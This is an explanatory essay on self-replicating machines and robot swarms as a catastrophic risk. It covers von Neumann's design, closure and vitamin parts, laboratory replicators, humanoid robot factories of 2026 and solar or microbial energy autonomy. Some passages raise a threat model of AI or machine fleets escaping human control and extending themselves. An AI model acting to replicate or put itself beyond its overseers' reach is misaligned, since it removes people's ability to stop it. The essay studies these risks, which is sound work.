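# Self-replicating robots and networked swarms as a catastrophic risk

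## What is the scenario, and where did it come from?

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, can make a working copy of itself from parts or materials it finds or is given. Nobody has yet built one that does this from raw materials without human help. Mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the 1940s, mostly for its economic promise, because a population of replicators could keep increasing its output as it grew, unlike a factory that produces goods at a steady rate. The same capacity for growth could make replicators dangerous. If machines copied themselves, gathered their own energy, coordinated over a decentralised network and resisted outside interference, they might multiply faster than people could destroy or disable them, and they would take up land, materials and energy that people and other living things need. Engineers are working on each of these capabilities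 separately, mostly for ordinary reasons such as cheaper manufacturing or protection against hackers.

In one hypothetical case, a company sets up a mine in a desert. Its machines dig ore, refine it, make parts and assemble them into more machines, because a bigger fleet digs more ore. Solar panels, which the machines also make, supply the power. Software picks the next place to dig. The machines pass messages to one another by radio, and because thieves have tried to steal them, they accept commands only with the company's cryptographic key. Then the company goes bankrupt and the key is lost, so no one can order the machines to stop. The fleet keeps digging and crosses the edge of the lease onto farmland, where the soil also contains metal. When people wreck some of the machines, the rest route their messages around the gap and build replacements. Each machine is still doing the job its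 designers gave it, which requires neither malice nor a wish to survive.

The case depends on five functions: copying, energy, communication, security and decision-making. The solar panels give the fleet energy autonomy, the ability to keep running on energy it collects itself. The radios form a mesh network, in which devices relay each other's messages, so the network can work without a central hub. If the machines also decide what to do through local interactions, with no central controller, they are a swarm. A fleet whose mesh network only carries orders from headquarters is not a swarm, and a swarm doesn't need radio if its members respond to what they sense of their neighbours. Security here means that the machines reject commands from anyone without the key, and after the bankruptcy no one has it. Decision-making means any mechanism that lets the fleet choose a site or get round an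 obstacle without asking a person.

The story tacitly assumes that the machines can make everything they need. Closure is the share of the parts, energy and information needed for a copy that the system supplies itself. A vitamin part is a component that a replicator needs but cannot make. If the desert machines have to buy their computer chips, the chips are vitamin parts, and the fleet stops growing when the stock runs out, with or without the key. Whether a machine "can copy itself" therefore depends on what its surroundings provide. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made this point in 1962 with the example of a yawn, which reproduces itself very well in a room full of people. Taylor and Dorin (2020) retell the example in *From Idea to Reality*, their history of self-reproducing machines. The people supply nearly all of the machinery that reproduces a yawn, whereas a replicator in an open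 desert would have to bring nearly all of its own.

### Building machines, taking them over, and growing an industry

"Spread" can mean three different things here, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Physical replication creates new machines. Each copy requires material, energy and manufacturing time, and together these determine the doubling time, which is how long a population of machines, or its yearly output, takes to double.

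In software replication, a program gains control of machines that already exist. A worm, for example, is software that copies itself from one device to another without a person's help. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *More Recent Developments*, name Robert Morris's worm of November 1988 as one of the first to spread over the internet and do widespread damage. Copying a program takes almost no time or material, so a worm can spread far faster than a factory can build machines, but it can spread no further once it has infected every vulnerable device. Because copying is so easy in software, researchers have long studied replication there. Taylor and Dorin recount that Nils Aall Barricelli was running self-copying patterns of numbers on a Princeton computer in 1953, some years before the first publications on physical devices that reproduced. A worm that spread through a fleet of robots would quickly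 put them under new control, or under nobody's, but it would not increase the number of robots.

Growth of an industry is the most familiar of the three. Factories make machine tools that go into new factories. People have done this for two centuries without calling it a runaway process, because they do much of the work, decide on the investment and can stop. No single machine copies itself, but the whole collection does. In a 1957 lecture, which Taylor and Dorin describe, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse set an engineering goal of finding the simplest workshop that could grow into a complete industrial plant. He called it a technical germ-cell. The difference between industrial growth and physical replication is therefore one of degree, and an industry comes closer to being a replicator as human labour and decisions drop out.

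### Size, and the difference between assembling and replicating

Replicators also differ in size, and much of the public fear is about the smallest. A microscopic replicator would build copies of itself from molecules and might feed on living matter, as bacteria do. Building one would require a kind of molecular manufacturing that does not exist. A replicator of ordinary size would consist of motors, metal, solar panels and electronics, all of which industry already makes. It would also be slower and easier to see, and it would depend on mines, furnaces and chip plants or some substitute for them. The networked robot scenario involves machines of ordinary size, so calculations about microscopic replicators eating the biosphere would need substantial revision before they could apply to it.

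Self-replication, in which an existing thing brings about another of its kind, differs from self-assembly, in which loose parts form a structure on their own, as molecules do when a crystal grows. The two can overlap. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) count simple mechanical devices of the 1950s as replicators that worked by the self-assembly of components. But most self-assembly copies nothing. A crystal does in a sense extend its own pattern, but the mathematician John von Neumann considered it a trivial case. He wanted machines that could also pass on changes in their design.

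The distinction between self-replication and self-assembly has mattered in legislation. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that required a safety study covering "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature. The signed law replaced this with a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Freitas and Merkle regret the change. They quote the commentator Glenn Reynolds, who objected that researchers had already demonstrated self-assembling devices, so under a narrow reading of the law, the government would be studying something already known.

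### The idea before 1986

Taylor, in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, traces speculation about machines that reproduce back to the seventeenth century. The danger appeared in fiction well before it appeared in engineering. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots. After they revolt, the last humans can bargain only with the written formula that the robots need to make more of themselves. In terms of closure, the robots have the labour and the factory but lack the information. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, compare the struggle over the formula to a struggle over the robots' DNA.

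Von Neumann turned the subject into a theory. In a 1948 lecture, he asked whether a machine built from about a dozen kinds of elementary parts could construct exact copies of itself when placed in a store of those parts. He showed that it could, using a design in which the machine follows a description of itself to build a new machine, then copies the description into it. He was looking for principles by which machines might produce more complicated machines, not studying hazards. His design settled the logic of copying but left the rest of the engineering open. Taylor and Dorin point out that he left aside fuel and energy, and that the machine has no means of repairing itself, so almost any damage from outside could disable it.

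Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac", published in November 1955, is an early picture of a factory network that nobody can stop. After a war, the survivors want to take back their economy from the automatic factories that ran it during the fighting, but they cannot tell the factories that the war is over. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but "the network itself is unbounded", as one character says, and its search teams go on stripping the land of minerals. At the end, a factory close to destruction shoots out a stream of metal seeds, which grow into miniature factories. The danger in the story comes from factories that carry out their last valid orders after people have lost the channel for changing them, rather than from rebellion or malfunction. Freitas and Merkle mention a claim that Dick had finished the story by October 1954, which would put it ahead of the first practical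 engineering proposal.

A year later, the mathematician Edward F. Moore made the engineering proposal in *Scientific American*. He wanted "artificial living plants", machines that would take their materials from air, water and soil and their energy from sunlight. The first would stand on the seashore, taking magnesium from the seawater and silicon from the beach, and people would harvest them like cotton or mahogany. He saw that such machines would have to be small or very thin, because the energy needed to build a machine rises with its mass, while the sunlight it collects rises only with its surface area. A machine twice as large in every dimension needs about eight times the energy but collects only four times the light.

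Moore also calculated that if a plant took one year to reproduce, one plant would become more than a billion in thirty years (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), and this calculation has recurred in discussions of the subject ever since. He added that nobody could let the plants multiply indefinitely, because "they would soon fill up the oceans and the continents" (reprinted in Freitas and Merkle). He proposed building in a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could harvest them. He also advised against giving the machines any ability to evolve, in case they took on undesirable characteristics. Taylor and Dorin note that he gave ecological problems only one sentence. Moore thought that in the best case the project would take five to ten years and cost $50 to $70 million. Seventy years later nobody has built such a plant, which is a reason to be cautious about both optimistic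 and pessimistic forecasts in this field.

His ocean machines reappear in *The Rise and Fall of Humanity*, an often ironic 1970 essay in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. In the essay, the machines multiply and overpopulate the seas until people must hunt down the last of these "mechanical whales".

The best-known early warning came from the physicist Freeman Dyson in *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, a lecture he gave in London in May 1972 (republished 2002). He imagined an "egg machine" that, with the right program, would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Used unwisely, he said, the technology offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Later writers quote that phrase, but the passage is mostly hopeful, and in the next sentence Dyson promises relief from all the purely economic difficulties of mankind. He supposed that people might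 strictly limit such machines on Earth, leaving ocean mining to corals and oysters bred for the purpose, and that the machines' true place was on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids. He also stated, without argument, that the programs and their execution would always remain under human control, an assumption that runaway scenarios drop.

NASA explored the space version in a 1980 summer study of a lunar factory that would enlarge itself. Its participants worried more about control than Dyson had. According to Taylor and Dorin, they suggested that a machine sophisticated enough to reproduce and survive in largely unstructured surroundings would probably also need some ability to reprogram itself. If that is right, the flexibility that lets a replicator work in such surroundings also makes its behaviour harder to foresee. Freitas and Merkle later argued instead that engineers could design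 useful replicators that cannot evolve, provided that people kept hold of the control system or the supply of materials.

### Gray goo, and the return through AI and robots

K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, described a molecular-scale version of the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones even with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called the outcome gray goo to make the point that machines could outcompete living things and still be worthless, though they need not be gray or gooey. Freitas and Merkle prefer the term global ecophagy, the eating of the environment. Drexler later tried to calm the fear, as the title of the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*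 (2004) indicates, but gray goo remained the popular image of a replicator disaster.

More recently, the subject has returned in discussions of artificial intelligence. A 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee warned that self-replicating robots, especially nanorobots, might be hard to control and dangerous to humanity and the environment. Under one of the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute developed in 2017, AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Taylor and Dorin counted more than 3,800 AI researchers and other endorsers of the principles by about 2020. The wording covers both software and physical replication, such as a program that copies itself across data centres or a robot that builds robots.

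Moore and Dyson imagined self-replicating machines that contained a whole industry, and Drexler imagined something like an artificial bacterium. A humanoid robot run by sufficiently capable AI could in principle work in the mines, foundries and assembly lines that already exist, including the lines that make robots. The replicator would then be the industry together with its robots, which is closer to Zuse's workshop and Čapek's factory than to gray goo. The endpoint of this development would be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that control enough physical infrastructure to maintain and extend themselves without human labour. The obstacle is the many jobs that people still do in such an industry, from repairing furnaces to making chips.

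## How can a machine copy itself, and how far have existing machines got?

Von Neumann's design from the late 1940s lets a machine build a copy as complex as itself. Factories are usually more complicated than the things they make, and if the same were true of machines that build machines, each generation would be simpler than the last until one could build nothing. The design avoids this decline by using an arrangement that living cells also have.

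### Constructor, copier, controller and description

The design consists of a body and a description. The description is a passive string of instructions, such as a punched tape. The body contains a constructor, which can read any description and build the machine it specifies from parts lying around, and a copier, which can duplicate any description without acting on it. A controller switches the other two on and off in the right order. To reproduce, the machine goes through three steps:

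1. The controller passes the description to the constructor, which builds a second body with its own constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller switches on the copier, which duplicates the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the second body and releases it.

A machine consisting of a body, D, and a description of that body, φ(D), produces another D + φ(D), which can do the same.

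The machine must both read its description and copy it. Without a copier, the constructor would have to build the whole new machine by reading the description. The description would then have to specify every part of the new machine, including the new machine's description, which would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. The copier avoids this regress by reproducing the marks on the tape one by one without interpreting them, so the tape needs to describe only the machine's body. The constructor is still necessary because a copier alone would only produce more tapes.

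Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect its own body piece by piece instead of carrying a description on tape. He preferred the tape because a working body does not stay still while it is being examined.

Keeping the description separate from the body also gives the machine heredity. Damage to the body isn't inherited, because the next machine is built from the tape, but a change in the tape passes to every descendant. Von Neumann considered a tape that also specifies an extra device, F, with no role in reproduction. The machine then builds a copy of itself plus F, and a random change in the F portion of the tape can produce a new variety that passes the change to its own offspring. A change in the portion for the constructor or copier will usually leave the offspring sterile. Cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, while other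 molecules copy the DNA regardless of what it encodes. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann later worked out the scheme as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state according to the states of its neighbours. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete implementation in 1995, with slightly altered rules. The machine's body took up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315, and it needed about 63 billion steps to make one copy. At a thousand steps a second, that would take two years, and Nobili and Pesavento had not yet seen the machine replicate when they published. Since 2008, a faster algorithm has cut the time to minutes. Replication is easier on the grid than in the physical world, because the construction arm can create a new part by changing the state of a blank cell, and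 cells never run out of power.

### Why the last few per cent matter

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, divides closure into matter, energy and information closure. A system has full matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material and part in the copy. It has energy closure if it can collect enough usable energy for the work, and information closure if it can supply the plans, programs and moment-to-moment control that the work requires. A workshop that made all its own parts but took its electricity from the grid would have full matter closure but no energy closure. The report also distinguishes the ability to make every kind of part from the ability to make enough of them, and to make them fast enough.

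Take a machine of 100 kilograms that makes 95 kilograms of each copy, including the frame, gears, wiring and solar panels. It has to import the remaining 5 kilograms: say 3.5 of motors, 1.4 of bearings and 0.1 of chips. A warehouse with one tonne of these vitamin parts holds 200 sets, so the fleet can add 200 machines and then it stops growing. In general, an imported stock of mass S is enough for

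S / (m × (1 − c))

copies, where m is the mass of one machine and c is closure by mass. If the stock always contained the right mix of parts, one tonne would be enough for 100 copies at 90 per cent closure, 200 at 95 per cent, 1,000 at 99 per cent and 10,000 at 99.9 per cent. Only at 100 per cent does the limit disappear.

The right mix matters because a bearing cannot replace a chip. Suppose engineers change the machine so that it makes its own motors and bearings. Closure by mass rises from 95 to 99.9 per cent, but the warehouse still holds 200 sets of chips, so the fleet still stops after 200 new machines. The scarcest part sets the limit, and that part may weigh only a few grams, so a high percentage by mass is weak evidence that a machine can spread.

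Regular deliveries of parts limit how fast the fleet can grow, rather than how large it can get. If a supplier sends 20 sets of chips a month, the fleet can grow by 20 machines a month whether it has a hundred members or ten thousand. Runaway growth requires each new machine to add to the rate of building, which extra machines can't do while the fleet is short of chips.

The missing parts tend to be missing because the equipment for making them is itself hard to make. Suppose the designers add a 50-kilogram grinder for bearings, and the grinder contains 10 kilograms of precision parts that the system can't produce. If every machine carries its own grinder, a copy now weighs 150 kilograms, of which 13.6 must come from outside. Closure has fallen from 95 to about 91 per cent, although the machine can do more than before. If a hundred machines share one grinder, closure for the whole group rises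 to about 96 per cent. Something like an industrial district can therefore reach high closure more easily than a single robot can. Chips are the extreme case, since a chip plant contains far more specialised equipment than most of the machines that use its products.

### A lunar factory and a kitchen-table printer

The NASA participants envisaged a factory that would start from a seed of about 100 tonnes landed on the Moon. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, workshops would shape the parts and other robots would assemble them, all under a canopy of solar cells. The participants thought the factory might reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The vitamin parts would be light things that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

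That would be a great success for a space programme, because each new 100-tonne factory would need only 4 to 10 tonnes from Earth. People could also stop the copying by stopping the rockets, although it could continue until the stock on the Moon ran out. Designers could keep this dependence on Earth deliberately. But the percentages were estimates for a paper design, and nobody has built the factory.

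People have built a much more modest machine, called RepRap. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in the mid-2000s to develop a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. In May 2008 his team completed a second printer using plastic parts that the first had printed. The early machine could make roughly half its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. People supplied the motors, electronics, steel rods and plastic, and assembled the printer by hand.

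Even so, the team estimated that people had built about 4,500 of the machines in two and a half years. Bowyer had planned for the printer to rely on people. He compared it to a flower that needs insects, since it makes useful goods for people and they assemble its copies. Like Ashby's yawn, the printer depends on its surroundings, in this case electronics shops and enthusiasts. A vitamin part limits a replicator only if it is hard to get. The printers' 50 per cent gap hardly mattered, although the people who filled it could stop whenever they lost interest.

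### Laboratory robots that copy themselves

Most laboratory demonstrations begin with modules, standard units that already contain motors, electronics and connectors. A modular robot copies itself by joining spare modules into the same arrangement as its own. Freitas and Merkle pointed out in 2004 that in most designs of this type, the robot cannot manufacture its own modules. Of the early proposals they listed, only one, by an inventor named Bishop, included assembling modules from simpler parts.

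They also reported a plan by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel for closing the gap gradually. Designers would start with a robot made of a few very complex parts, in surroundings that contained plenty of them. Once it could copy itself, they would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each, and try again. After ten rounds, the robot would have about a thousand times as many parts, each about a thousandth as complex. Under this plan, progress means using simpler parts, and the published demonstrations have not got far.

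Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University described the best-known of these machines in *Nature* in 2005. Their robot was a stack of four cubes, each 10 centimetres across. Each cube was cut diagonally so that one half could swivel against the other, and it gripped its neighbours with electromagnets. By swivelling its cubes, the stack could bend over, pick up another cube from a fixed feeding point and set it down to start a second stack. When the second stack became too tall for the first to reach over, the second stack bent to help with its own construction. The process took about two and a half minutes and needed no human steering. The experimenters kept the feeding points stocked, and the table supplied electricity through contacts in its surface.

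People had also installed the complete replication program in each cube's processor beforehand, so the robots did not need von Neumann's copier. An error in one robot's program would therefore not pass to its offspring. The cubes reproduced an arrangement of parts, but they lacked the kind of heredity that von Neumann wanted.

Kiju Lee and Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University tried to give the robot more of the work. In 2007 they described a robot that assembled a copy of itself from low-complexity modules, none of which could work as a robot alone. They argued that researchers should grade self-replication by how complexity is distributed, so that a robot that joins many simple parts ranks above one that plugs a battery into an otherwise finished copy. By that standard their robot was an advance on the cubes because its parts were simpler, but it relied partly on a workspace that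 the experimenters had prepared.

The replicators that come closest to finding their own raw material are made of living cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported on xenobots, small clusters of frog embryo cells that swim by beating the hairs on their surface. When the researchers put xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells, the xenobots pushed the cells into piles. After about five days, the larger piles had grown hairs and begun to swim, and some went on to make piles of their own. Ordinary spherical xenobots completed at most two rounds of this process. An evolutionary algorithm predicted that a C-shaped parent would sweep up cells more effectively, and when the researchers cut xenobots into this shape, the process continued for up to four rounds.

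The xenobots really do reproduce over several generations, which none of the modular robots described here has done. But they stop reproducing if the researchers don't add fresh cells, and each cell is already a complete living thing with far more machinery than any robot module. The offspring also don't inherit the parent's C shape, because piles of cells grow into round clusters whatever the shape of the parent. The xenobots have little bearing on machines made of metal and silicon, because no comparable ready-made parts for those machines exist in nature.

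Lipson's laboratory, by then at Columbia University, returned to modular robots in 2025 with a project called "robot metabolism". Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues built bar-shaped modules that could lengthen, shorten and connect by magnets at their ends. Separate bars joined into flat shapes, which folded up into a tetrahedron that could crawl. One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The team imagined robots that grow and repair themselves with parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Such machines would be harder to disable permanently, because the survivors could use parts from the wrecks. However, taking parts from other robots doesn't increase the total number of modules, which grows only when someone manufactures more.

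In October 2026, the same laboratory moved from robots that grow to robots that reproduce. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module made of two hollow triangular segments with two motorised joints between them. It contains a battery, a small computer and magnets, and it can fold from a flat shape into a three-dimensional one. Three modules make a robot called the trilobite, and five make one called the seal. To reproduce, a robot moves towards a spare module until the magnets catch, then goes on to the next. Once it has collected as many modules as its own body contains, the new modules fold into a second robot, and a programmed set of opposing movements pulls the two apart.

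The authors call this budding because the parent stays whole. They write the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

where O is the set of modules in the parent, E is the set of spare modules in the surroundings, and R is a connected robot made from a set. They also define an index of where the modules end up, which equals 1 if the parent keeps all of its own and the offspring consists entirely of new ones. The process they demonstrated has an index of 1. To count as a copy, the offspring must have the same pattern of connections as the parent. The authors acknowledge that this is not sufficient, because a flat, unfolded offspring would pass the same test.

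A human operator steered the robot by sending it one command at a time, a step forward or a turn to the left or right, and judged by eye whether the modules had docked. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape, which is too few to show how often the method fails. The offspring seal turned on command, but the team had not tested whether it could collect modules and produce a second generation. The system is less advanced than the cubes of 2005 in that it needs an operator, but more advanced in that its modules lay scattered on the ground and carried their own batteries, whereas the cubes relied on fixed feeding points and a powered table. People made every working part of both systems, and there has been little progress in twenty-one years toward machines that make their own.

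### Factories where robots help to build robots

Humanoid robot factories start much closer to raw materials than the laboratory modules do, but the robots do only a small part of the work. Figures from three factories that began operating in 2026 indicate roughly how small that part is, though most come from the companies themselves.

UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen, started production at a plant in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the plant's annual capacity as 10,000 humanoids and describes the arrangement as "robots making robots". Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026) reports that these claims come from a company announcement on the messaging service WeChat. *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, points out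 that 10,000 robots a year and one robot every ten minutes are design targets, and that no humanoid there assembles another from start to finish.

UBTECH's own robots mostly move things. Its wheeled Cruzr models load and unload pallets, sort components and carry them to the workstations. People, robot arms and other dedicated machines do much of the precision assembly, according to Sözcü. Each humanoid has more than 2,000 screws, and Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* describes robot arms that help workers to tighten them. Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi* lists robot arms, driverless carts and rotating worktables on the final assembly line. Many modern factories use similar equipment. These machines are ordinary industrial robots rather than the factory's product, so building more humanoids doesn't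 create more of them.

At one robot every ten minutes, the line would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 208 eight-hour days, to build 10,000 robots, so it could meet the target without running around the clock. Demand may limit production more than the line's speed does. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026), and at that pace a full year's sales would fill less than a fifth of the new plant's capacity. The company does not appear to have published an output total for Liuzhou since the opening. It plans to make and deliver more than 10,000 industrial humanoids over 2026 and 2027 together, as 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* reported in late November.

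XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, launched a production line for its humanoid robot, IRON, on 8 September. One IRON walked off the line at the launch, and the company said that machines performed more than 80 per cent of the core manufacturing processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). That figure covers automation of any kind, and only on XPeng's own line, not its suppliers'. IRON will first work in XPeng's showrooms, helping to sell cars, so for now this is a highly automated robot factory, not a case of robots reproducing.

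By November XPeng had moved the start of production to January 2027, with a launch for outside customers in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). XPeng says its line can assemble a robot every 150 seconds and hopes to sell tens of thousands in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*. At that speed, one eight-hour shift would produce 192 robots a day. BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026) reports that XPeng had not yet sold any.

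1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO, has gone furthest in making its own parts. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes a plant in Hayward, California, where automated lines wind copper wire into motor coils and weld battery packs, and other lines produce the robot's hands and artificial tendons. This plant is much closer to matter closure than one that bolts together parts from suppliers. But the computer in each robot comes from the chip designer Nvidia, and 1X describes making battery packs, not the cells inside them.

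More than 200 people worked at Hayward in April 2026. NEO robots stocked parts for the human assemblers and did simple warehouse jobs. TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* describes a promotional video showing the same division of labour, with robots fetching and sorting while people assemble the bodies. The robots also collected data to improve their own software while they worked, according to Oitzman (2026) in *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility*.

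The 10,000 robots a year that 1X advertises is also a capacity figure, and it depends on a second site that was due to open later in the year. The company has published one output figure, 17,000 motors since production started. It also says that each hand has 22 independent movements with a motor for each, so a pair of hands needs 44. If the total includes hand motors, 17,000 would be enough for fewer than 400 robots. The first robots went to the company's own research and home tests, according to Oitzman. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the factory was still producing in November, but NEO could do only basic household tasks alone and relied on a remote human operator for the rest. A robot that needs a person to guide it through an unfamiliar chore does not yet replace a worker on an assembly line.

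Other manufacturers have produced many more robots. AgiBot, a Chinese firm, says that it had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026 and shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). A different market research firm puts those shipments at about 8,400, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, so even the basic counts are uncertain by more than a tenth. The same article reports that PrimeBOT, a maker of consumer robots, went from its 5,000th machine to its 10,000th in two weeks. At a constant production rate, doubling the total again would take four weeks, so the total will not keep doubling every fortnight unless somebody builds more lines.

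The phrase "robots building robots" can cause the same confusion. In the mid-1990s, students and professors at the University of Massachusetts built a computer-controlled LEGO factory that assembled LEGO cars in seven steps. Freitas and Merkle observe that although the factory handled the same kind of parts it was made of, it could not copy itself because it made cars rather than LEGO factories. Similarly, the humanoid plants make robots rather than more plants. For robots to multiply through their own work, they would also have to help build the assembly lines, machine tools and suppliers' plants.

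Robot makers rely on many suppliers, as is easiest to see in China. UBTECH says that more than 93 per cent of the supply chain for its newest model, the Walker S3, is domestic, and a Chinese industry survey lists over 400 companies in the sector, from parts makers to software firms, according to 聯合新聞網. That percentage is a kind of closure, but it describes a national economy full of human workers. A UBTECH vice-president said that mass production was inseparable from this supply chain, Antena 3 reports. Tesla's new California line for its Optimus humanoid also depends on Chinese supplies, since limits on Chinese rare-earth magnets are among its unsolved problems, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

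Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, expects robots to take over the rest of the chain. Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* summarises an interview in which he predicted a self-sufficient system where robots build robots, data centres and chip plants, and also do the mining and refining. He was sure that this was less than ten years away and said his bet would be three. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, and his company's robots were stocking shelves at the time of its April announcement. But the jobs he listed are the ones robots would have to take over before a robot industry became a replicator.

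The table compares what each system does for itself with what comes from outside.

| System | What it makes or does itself | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's automaton (simulated since 1995) | Builds its body and copies its description | The grid and its rules; no need for fuel or raw materials |
| NASA lunar factory (1980, design only) | An estimated 90–96% of its parts, plus solar power | Chips, bearings and precision instruments |
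| RepRap printer (2008) | About half its parts, not counting fasteners | Motors, electronics, rods, plastic, electricity and human assembly |
| Cornell cube robots (2005) | Stacks cubes into a second robot without steering | Finished cubes with the program installed, feeding points and a powered table |
| Lee and Chirikjian's robot (2007) | Assembles a copy from simpler modules | The modules and a prepared workspace |
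| Xenobots (2021) | Push loose cells into piles that become new xenobots, for up to four rounds | Living frog cells and a dish that researchers restock |
| Columbia "robot metabolism" (2025) | Joins bars into larger bodies and adds spare ones; makes no copy | Finished bars with motors and batteries |
| Budding robots of Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Collect modules, fold them into a second robot and separate from it | Finished modules with batteries, and a human operator |
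| UBTECH, Liuzhou (2026) | Its robots move, sort and deliver parts | People, robot arms and other machines for assembly; a national supply chain |
| XPeng, Guangzhou (2026) | Nothing yet: IRON's first job is in showrooms | An automated line, its operators and suppliers |
| 1X, Hayward (2026) | Its robots stock parts and do simple warehouse work | More than 200 staff, automated part-making lines, Nvidia computers and raw materials |

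## Where would the machines get their energy?

A robot that carries parts around a factory needs electricity for its motors and computer. Smelting metal, shaping parts and producing chips for another robot also take energy, which in the humanoid factories comes from outside the robots. To copy itself without an outside supply, a machine would have to collect more energy than it uses for driving, flying or computing. Some machines now run for days or weeks on energy they collect, but none of them uses any of it to build another machine.

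### Sunlight

Zephyr, an uncrewed solar aircraft, flew for more than 67 days in early 2025, according to its maker, the Airbus subsidiary AALTO (2025). It has a 25-metre wingspan but weighs only 70 kilograms, and it flies in the stratosphere, above most of the weather. Aircraft of this type use sunlight to run their motors and charge their batteries by day, then fly on the batteries until morning.

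AALTO announced that the flight "terminated safely" over the Indian Ocean. Aerospace America reported that the company had to ditch the aircraft, for reasons it was still investigating. The magazine also reported that the previous record-holder crashed in 2022 when it hit a storm during its descent. Zephyr also needs people to launch and remotely pilot it, and it has yet to reach the 200 days that AALTO wants for commercial services.

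Bad weather can use up a solar aircraft's energy reserves. Skydweller, which has the wingspan of a Boeing 747, stayed up for 192 hours and 14 minutes in April and May 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days*). Long storms on the return flight drained its energy, according to Bug's *Autonomna solarna letjelica Skydweller izdržala osam dana u zraku*, and it came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Short winter days also make year-round flight difficult, according to New Atlas' *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours*. Sceye (2026) reports that its solar airship kept its power through every night of a flight of more than 12 days. But these aircraft have to be extremely light to stay up, so they could hardly carry a workshop or power it.

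A machine on the ground can simply stop when its battery runs down. The FarmDroid FD20, a field robot that sows seeds and hoes weeds, has four solar panels that deliver up to 20 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Farm Show's *Solar-Powered Robot Seeds & Weeds*. The Technical University of Munich reports that a full battery lasts about seven hours at night, after which the robot waits until it has power again. It can go through a season without anyone recharging it, but the farmer has to map the field for it and restart it by hand if anything touches its safety wire.

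### Flies, sludge and wood chips

Researchers in Bristol, England, have built a series of robots called EcoBots that get their energy from organic matter. The robots use microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food in one chamber and pass some of its electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen from the air and hydrogen ions that have crossed a membrane to form water as waste.

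The first EcoBot robot ran on glucose, and the second, EcoBot-II, ran on dead flies. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe putting one fly in each of EcoBot-II's eight fuel cells. The 780-gram robot stood still for about 14 minutes at a time to store energy, then moved for two or three seconds. It averaged 8.3 centimetres an hour over a half-metre course. In longer trials it ran for 11 days on average and covered about 2 metres. People fed it by hand, and for the first five days they also moistened its electrodes once a day.

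EcoBot-III could feed itself, but only from a dispenser, so it didn't have to find food in the wild. It took in partly processed sewage, distributed it to 48 fuel cells and emptied its waste once a day, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010). It extracted only about 1 per cent of the chemical energy in its food. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues report in *EcoBot-III* (2010) that it ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human intervention. *Microbial fuel cells*, a review of the technology, counts it as the first self-sustaining robot of this kind because it completed the whole cycle of eating, digesting and excreting.

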